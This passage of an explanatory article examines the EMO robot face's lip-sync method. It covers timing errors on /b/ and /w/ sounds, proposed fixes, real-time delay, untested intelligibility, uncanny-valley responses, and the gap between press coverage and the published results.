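Any earlier anticipation must therefore come from the target video. If Wav2Lip shows the lips rounding 150 milliseconds before a /w/, EMO will copy that. Wav2Lip was trained on real speakers, so its videos probably include some early movement. But the network that scored its lip-sync during training compared video and sound only a fifth of a second at a time, so Wav2Lip may have learned little about movements that start well before their sounds. The latent error can't reveal late movement in the target video, because a robot that copies a late target perfectly still scores well.

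Delaying the voice would not fix it either. When a person says "we", the lips start rounding early but spread for the vowel at the normal time. If the voice played 100 milliseconds later, the robot's lips would start rounding early enough, but they would also spread 100 milliseconds too soon.

### The proposed remedy

As an "important next step", Hu and colleagues suggest adding a module trained on recordings that contain matching sound, video and motor positions. Their present data link pictures to motor commands, through the robot's random movements, and pictures to speech, through computer-made videos, but no recordings combine all three.

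With all three, a network could learn how early each motor has to start for the lips to be ready on time, allowing for any delay caused by the skin. The researchers hope this would reduce "residual asynchrony". The phrase implies that some mistiming remains, although elsewhere they describe the robot's movements as free of visible lags.

The researchers do not explain where the correct examples would come from. If EMO simply recorded itself speaking with its current software, the new module would learn the same mistakes. Someone would first have to select the best performances or correct their timing, perhaps by comparing them with recordings of people.

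The module would also need to receive the sound before the audience hears it. EMO's voice is synthetic, so the computer can generate the next 300 milliseconds of speech before the loudspeaker plays them. In a conversation, though, holding the sound back could delay each reply by up to 300 milliseconds.

### More motors, data and context

The authors' other suggestions are more general. One is to increase the models' "context depth". To cover the next 300 milliseconds, the motor network would need the current latent vector and the next nine, instead of just the next one.

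In the press release, Hu uses a similar term differently, to mean how much of a conversation the AI can take into account. He says a longer "context window of the conversation" will make the robot's gestures more sensitive to context. The published motor network receives no words, so a longer conversation would not help it form a /w/.

Another suggestion is a loss function that better reflects the mismatches people notice. The closure loss already does this for open lips, but it leaves out the corners of the mouth, which are important for puckering, so training adds no extra penalty when the corners fail to come forward for a /w/.

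More training data would help most if it included the difficult lip shapes. Another 20,000 random faces might contain very few tight puckers, whereas a session devoted to /b/ and /w/ would contain many. More data would not correct any mistakes in the images Wav2Lip generates.

Extra degrees of freedom could let engineers control the stretches of lip between EMO's four holders. *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* describes a robot head with four more degrees of freedom in its mouth than EMO has. The head's developers present a set of pictures as evidence that it can produce the full range of lip movements, including closing and rounding.

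AheadForm also seems to be adding more control points. Tuttoggi.info's *Cina, robot umanoide ultra-realistico stupisce alla WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that the robot AheadForm showed at the World AI Conference in July has more than 200 control points and can reproduce the movements of 43 facial muscles. The article does not specify how many of these points are in the lips or whether each has its own motor.

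### How long would a person have to wait?

Hu and colleagues repeatedly describe EMO's lip-sync as "real-time", but they give no figure for its delay. The term can mean that the software produces each movement as fast as the robot needs it, or that the robot responds promptly. A system that issues 30 commands a second but takes five seconds to start would be real-time only in the first sense.

In a live conversation, the system has to generate the reply, the voice and the target video before the lips can move. Some of these steps could overlap, but the paper does not report whether they do. People usually answer each other within a few tenths of a second, so even a short wait at each step could make the robot seem slow.

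Fu and colleagues sped up their robot partly by skipping the video, but they don't report how long a person waits for an answer either.

The description of the singing film also uses the phrase "in real-time", but the song was a finished recording, so the film can't show the delay in a conversation.

### Do the lips help anyone understand?

Hu and colleagues argue that seeing a speaker's lips helps people understand speech. They warn that if the robot fails to seal its lips on an /m/ or a /p/, the mismatch will "disrupt intelligibility". But they did not test whether EMO's lips help or hinder listeners, or whether anyone can lip-read the robot.

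EMO's two difficult sounds matter because they are among the easiest to see. A viewer can usually tell "bet", "wet" and "get" apart with the sound off, since "bet" begins with closed lips, "wet" with rounded lips and "get" with neither. If EMO only partly closes or rounds its lips, the three words will start to look alike. Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing people silent clips of such words and asking which one the robot said.

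A second test could play sentences in background noise with EMO's face visible, hidden or moving only its jaw, and count how many words listeners understood. Listeners might understand fewer words with the face visible than with it hidden, because seeing a poorly formed /b/ could make them hear a different sound, an effect called the McGurk illusion.

### The rest of the face

The published method controls only the mouth, so it does not time nods, glances or raised eyebrows to the speech. The head and eyes do move in the lab's footage, but Science News Explores' *Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy?* describes their movements as "still a bit jerky" and the lip movements as "very lifelike". Its reporter did not find the singing robot creepy, although they had found other humanlike robots creepy.

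The article quotes Martina Mara of Johannes Kepler University Linz, who studies how people respond to social robots. She calls the lip work "very impressive", but adds that people usually respond to "the overall consistency of the face" and not to a single feature. Consistent with this, viewers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with film dialogues gave the lowest ratings to performances where the speaker moved only the mouth.

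Alexander Diel, a neuroscientist at LVR University Hospital Essen who was not involved in the study, links the uncanny valley to "prediction error", the brain's response to something that does not fit what it expects. On that view, better lip movement could make a jerky eye movement stand out more, because viewers would expect more of the face. Nobody has tested this with EMO. Diel suggests avoiding the problem by showing simple expressions, such as smileys, on a screen.

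Some press coverage went much further than the researchers. Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately* claims that the robot moves its mouth "exactly like a human" and so avoids the uncanny valley, although the headline calls the face creepy and the article quotes Lipson on the robot's trouble with "B" and "W". Nautilus was closer to the paper, describing such robots as "far from lifelike". Hu and colleagues call their robots "still far from natural".

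Lipson's team gives EMO slightly blue skin so that nobody will mistake it for a person, according to Science News Explores. But in Reuters' *Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans* (2026), Lipson guarantees that "before long, these robots are going to look so human".

### Does it improve by meeting people?

Lipson says EMO's "B" and "W" sounds will probably improve "with time and practice". This is plausible if practice means more sessions in front of a camera. The team stopped after four rounds of refining the robot's movements, and more rounds focused on closed and puckered lips might give the motor network better examples.

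The published system does not fulfill the second promise, that EMO will get better the more it interacts with people. Its training ends before it performs, so it does not learn during use. The Debrief quotes Lipson comparing the promised improvement to the way a child learns by observing and imitating adults.

EMO would learn little about its lips from a conversation, because the cameras in its eyes face the other person, who is unlikely to point out that its lips stayed open on a /b/. To learn from conversations, the robot would need a view of its own mouth, a way to judge whether each shape suited the sound, and software that used those judgments to retrain the motor network. The team could then film it speaking the same sentences before and after a month of conversations to see whether it had improved.

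AheadForm's robots may become better companions without getting better at lip-sync. In his July interview with 第一财经, Hu described Character Mind, a system that connects the robot to a chatbot and gives it memories and a consistent personality. He said the company's robots could now converse naturally and interact perhaps as well as a 10-year-old child. He added that a weakness in any one part, whether hardware, software or appearance, limits the whole robot. In the published excerpts, he did not discuss the "B" and "W" sounds or whether the lips learn from conversation.

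In September, a robot called Elf Xuan, apparently from AheadForm's Elf line, sang at a technology conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Hyper-lifelike humanoid robot sings at Shanghai tech conference* (2026) tells viewers to "look twice" because the singer is not human, but gives no measurements of its lip-sync. The Creative Machines Lab's page about EMO's album reports no results beyond those from January. Other researchers could use the published code and data to look for the cause of the "B" and "W" errors.
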